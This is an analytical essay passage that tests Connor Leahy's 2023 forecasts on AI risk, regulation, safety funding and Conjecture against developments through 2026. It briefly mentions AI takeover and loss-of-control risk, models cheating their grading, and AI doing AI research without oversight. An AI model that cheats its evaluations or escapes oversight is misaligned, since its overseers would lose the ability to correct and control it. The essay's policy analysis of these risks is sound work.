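Some experts now give odds for AI that are closer to the ones Leahy wrongly gave for the bomb. One is Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year was nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He put it significantly above 10 per cent if developers take no precautions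 that would slow them down much. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course.

Leahy's "most timelines" has no deadline, so his forecast is hard to compare with Christiano's. If a 10 per cent risk recurred every year, the cumulative risk would pass 50 per cent in the seventh year, but Christiano was describing one unusually dangerous year and didn't say that the risk would stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor are far more optimistic than either, because they expect society to adapt to AI much as it adapted to earlier technologies. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour it saw in tests would be outside them. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss of control possible.

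Christiano's view of how far iteration will go is also close to Leahy's. He expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will work out the rest themselves while they are rapidly becoming more capable. People would then be relying on AI systems to solve the control problem without yet knowing how to control those systems.

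## Could laboratories, governments or companies slow the race and pay for safety?

Leahy's motto is "don't be stupid", which he thinks is very different from "be smart". He tells the Future of Life Institute podcast that nobody can guarantee being smart, but people can learn to notice when they are about to harm themselves, and stop. He thinks the same is true of humanity. The smart response to AI would be for a government to nationalise everything and run one great project to solve alignment, but he tells Docker not even to think about that. The "not stupid" response would be for everyone building AGI to agree that it is too dangerous and not build it.

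As an example of everyday stupidity, Leahy said that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were "still illegal in the US". This is overstated, since the federal regulator had licensed one, Kalshi, in 2020.

Docker asks whether a laboratory that slowed down would hand the lead to a less scrupulous one. Leahy replies that this changes the question, because in a world that wasn't stupid the other laboratories would stop too. But laboratories can race without being stupid. Suppose each of two laboratories believes that its own AGI would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 30 per cent risk. If the rival is going ahead anyway, each thinks it can cut the risk by a third by building AGI first. Both carry on, even though both would prefer that nobody built it. They could stop if each could check that the other had stopped, or if both came to believe that disaster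 was almost certain whoever won. Leahy relies on the near-certainty of disaster in this interview and has since argued for checks as well.

### Who would have to stop?

Leahy narrows the problem by arguing that only the top laboratories matter. He thinks the next tier of American companies, such as Facebook, would cooperate because their leaders don't want to kill everyone, will listen to arguments and will obey the US government. He thinks Russia lacks the ability to compete. He says the Chinese are "so far behind" and calls the fear of Chinese AI a terrible meme. He describes Chinese science as slow, bureaucratic and full of ideology, and says many of the country's best researchers leave for the United States. He allows that China would matter if AGI took longer to arrive.

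Almost four years later, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and they are the strongest models that anyone can download and run. China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. A comparison of two sites can't measure the gap between two countries, but the reasons Epoch gives apply to the whole Chinese industry.

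Leahy was right that China wouldn't take the lead soon, but his explanation that its system stifles research looks wrong, because Chinese researchers have kept fairly close with much less hardware. If the American laboratories stopped tomorrow, Chinese ones might catch up within months, though they could take longer if they rely on American work to learn what is possible. An American halt would therefore slow the race for a while, but a lasting halt would need China's agreement.

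Leahy now takes China more seriously. In April 2026 he told Canadian senators that he doesn't support slowing data centre construction, because AI companies would move to China or rogue states and continue there (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2026).

Leahy also claims that laboratories are easier to coordinate with than governments because there are only a few of them. He would rather try to reach an agreement with DeepMind than with the US government. This claim was tested within two months, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leahy signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined him in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk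 of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leahy was right that these people were easy to reach, and they agreed with him about the danger, but their companies went on building more powerful models.

### What can Washington do?

Leahy is sure the US government has the power to stop AGI development. "If the US government said, no more AGI, there would be none", he tells Docker. But he doubts its competence. He expects officials to ignore AI while it looks like a subject for nerds, then to treat it as a threat to national security, which he says is the only thing that makes the government act. He expects "the behemoth to lumber into action" at that point and, by default, to break everything.

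On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

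Officials were therefore able to take leading models off the market without waiting for Congress, as Leahy had said they could. But Anthropic's models were back 19 days later, on 1 July. Officials also intervened only in the release of finished models, so a company that can't sell one model can still train the next, and Leahy is worried about what happens during development.

Competence is harder to judge from outside, partly because the administration has refused to release information about the scheme. The signs are mixed. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that Chris Fall, the head of the government's AI safety agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July after three months in the job, without a public explanation. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that in October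 President Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new group that also includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary. Leahy had predicted that intelligence services would get involved if AGI took five years or more, and Clayton's appointment came less than four years after that prediction.

The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, its job is to carry out an accord with six leading developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. At the task force's first meeting, members commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They also told Emil Michael, a fellow member,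 to set up a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

This looks like a government that can stop a model when it wants to but is still working out which models it should stop, rather than one that is breaking everything.

### From talking to laboratories to calling for a ban

In January 2023 Leahy said he was "very skeptical about governments trying to slow down AGI". He liked talking to officials, who were more willing to meet him than he had expected, and he invited any who were listening to email him. He wanted them to take the problem seriously and pay for research, but he didn't ask them to forbid anything.

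He changed his mind within the year. By autumn he was working with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI. Gabriel Alfour, his co-founder at Conjecture, had helped set up the nonprofit. In November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, though he had warned beforehand that it might not deal with systems more capable than people.

On 1 December 2025 he and Alfour testified before a committee of Canada's House of Commons. Leahy asked Canada to do three things, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025):

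1. recognise superintelligence publicly as a threat that could cause human extinction;
2. begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit its development;
3. prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

Leahy had changed his target as well as his method. In the podcast he treated superintelligence as a distraction from a simpler catastrophe, but now he wanted to ban it. One advantage of a ban is that it would leave existing products alone, many of which Leahy and Alfour told the committee they enjoy.

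Leahy cited 1987 as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty and supported the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The Protocol is an encouraging example of rivals cooperating, but it required less of them than slowing AI would. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, and nobody expected those chemicals to transform a country's economy or army. The nuclear treaty is a closer parallel, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

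Michael Barrett, a Conservative member, asked what would happen if Russia and China didn't take part. The witnesses replied that once a superintelligence exists, everyone loses, including the country that built it, because no country could control it. Until then, they said, there is a real incentive to race, because stronger systems bring large benefits to whoever can still control them.

This is a better account of the race than Leahy gave Docker, but it is incomplete. The witnesses also told the committee that developers probably won't recognise the first superintelligence until it is too late. A country racing for the benefits of controllable AI could therefore build a superintelligence without knowing it. For this reason, the witnesses want governments to regulate what they call precursors, such as AI that can do AI research without human oversight. They also want data centres to have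 kill switches and developers to release fewer models openly, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Such rules would affect far more companies than the ban itself, and the witnesses conceded that the list would have to keep changing.

Even some of Leahy's allies doubt governments would agree. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also campaigns against superintelligence, had told the same committee a week earlier that a global shutdown wasn't yet politically feasible. He proposed building the technical and legal means to carry one out later. Leahy and Alfour saw value in this but thought waiting for a clear warning was too dangerous.

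By April 2026 Leahy was calling for enforcement by the police and the armed forces. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications that trying to build superintelligence should be illegal. He wanted a "trust-but-verify" agreement in which countries would ban it at home, check on one another and punish those that cheat. If that failed, he thought countries should reserve the right to defend themselves, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. He didn't explain how this would work against a country with nuclear weapons.

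Senator Duncan Wilson compared stopping the companies to squeezing jelly, which comes out somewhere else. Senator Paula Simons said she didn't believe in "the Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and put her questions to the other witness, Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary. Laidlaw agreed that some kinds of AI should be off limits, but saw little sign of the international cooperation that Leahy's plan requires. She preferred compatible national laws that make companies manage their risks.

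Leahy had also become more critical of the companies. In 2023 he thought their leaders were people one could talk to, but now he compared the companies to "rogue nation-states" seeking power as well as money, and said they were moving fast to outrun legislation. In his experience, the main obstacle to regulation was that most lawmakers had never heard of the problem. By then, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to call for binding rules.

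A version of his proposal reached the US Congress that autumn. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. An American law would not bind China, so the bill would be at most the domestic half of the agreement Leahy wants.

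### Who should pay for safety?

Leahy wants the US government to put $10 billion into alignment through DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research. He says that in some governments as few as two people need to approve a $100 million project. He likes DARPA because nobody is surprised if it funds an invisibility cloak that doesn't work, whereas a charity that backs one embarrassing project gets complaints from its donors. He thinks this pressure has made the philanthropists who fund AI safety too cautious for a field in which nobody knows what will work.

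He expects most of the money to be wasted, and names several ways it could do harm:

- Researchers could spend it on making AI more powerful. Docker points out that critics tell this story about OpenAI, which began with safety in mind.
- Officials could fund only military uses, which Leahy considers extremely likely. Someone in the defence industry told him that armed forces hold back from using AI widely mainly because they can't interpret it or hold it accountable. Better interpretability would therefore also speed up military adoption, though he still thinks the research is worth doing.
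- AI safety could become a party-political issue, as climate change did.

Leahy would still prefer badly spent grants to no public funding, because he thinks a government that already provides funding is easier to persuade to spend it better. This is plausible if the money is merely wasted, but much less convincing if it funds more powerful AI, since by his own account that shortens the time left to solve the problem.

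Later in 2023, the British government funded a smaller version of what Leahy wanted, a £100 million taskforce on AI safety that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). But AISI's work testing models isn't the speculative research he had in mind.

The fight over AI regulation has not divided the political parties as neatly as Leahy feared. The campaign group Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from investors and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour safety rules had become major funders, according to Hashim and Irwin. The contest is more between parts of the industry and its critics than between the two parties, and Leahy says he has found support in both parties.

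Leahy guessed in 2023 that about 200 people worked full-time on alignment. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical researchers, so Leahy's guess was low but reasonable, given that "alignment" is a narrower category. The field grew quickly from a very small base, roughly doubling in three years.

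### Why Leahy chose a company

Leahy thought that without large public grants, alignment needed a startup. He called this a fact about present-day markets, not an ideology. A software company that gains users quickly is the most likely way to go from nothing to a billion dollars in a short time, whereas a nonprofit without a patron runs out of money. Relying on a patron is risky too, and he mentioned FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed two months earlier and ruined Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to AI safety. But Bankman-Fried had also invested in Leahy's company, Conjecture, so running a company hadn't protected Leahy from that risk.

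The argument also omits how often startups fail. An investor who backs a hundred can profit if one succeeds, but a research team that needs steady funding for years depends on a single company.

Docker objects that a company will do what is profitable instead of what is good. Leahy blames society's incentives, and says that capitalism is bad at pricing harm to outsiders. In a smarter society, he says, people could buy and sell shares in the good that a charity does. But he also approves of an essay arguing that people who act on bad incentives are to blame for doing so. If so, Conjecture's main protection against the profit motive was the character of its founders.

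In the long forum critique of 2023, anonymous writers complained that Conjecture had no clear plan for cases where profit and safety conflicted. They also thought its research was weak and that it had expanded too fast, from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22. An incubator Conjecture ran in 2022 to produce new independent researchers seems to have missed its goals, judging by its organiser's account. In Conjecture's defence, its secrecy meant outsiders could judge only part of its work, and it had already moved on from its first research plans.

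In March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective* that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. Conjecture had run for about four years without becoming the large, lasting source of money that had justified making it a company. ControlAI is a nonprofit, the type of organisation he had told Docker would be short of money. A campaign costs far less than training and studying advanced models, so his move doesn't quite refute his argument, but it suggests that he no longer thought a company was the best use of his time.

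### Could a company bind itself to share the profits?

Docker raises windfall clauses last, and Leahy calls them a "cute marketing stunt". He says nobody could enforce a contract to share the gold against someone who had both a handgun and the philosopher's stone, which turns base metal into gold. Medieval people, he says, would have laughed at the idea of enforcing a contract against a king, and he thinks a court would have at least as little power over the owner of an obedient AGI. He grants that some people who make these promises are sincere, and he trusts them more for trying, though dishonest people can make the same promises.

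OpenAI had made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with everything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

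Leahy was right to distrust the promise, but it failed much earlier than he imagined, and because OpenAI needed money rather than because an AGI had put it beyond the law. Up to $30 billion of funding led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The law still had some effect. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and the nonprofit kept formal control, which OpenAI had earlier proposed to end.

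A simplified calculation shows what the change could cost the public. Let C be the most that capped investors could receive and V the total to be shared out. Under the old rule, the nonprofit would get V − C once V passed C. Its new shares give it 0.26V, leaving aside any extra shares it might receive. The nonprofit does better with the shares only if V is less than about 1.35 times C. If V were ten times C, it would get 9C under the old rule and 2.6C from the shares.
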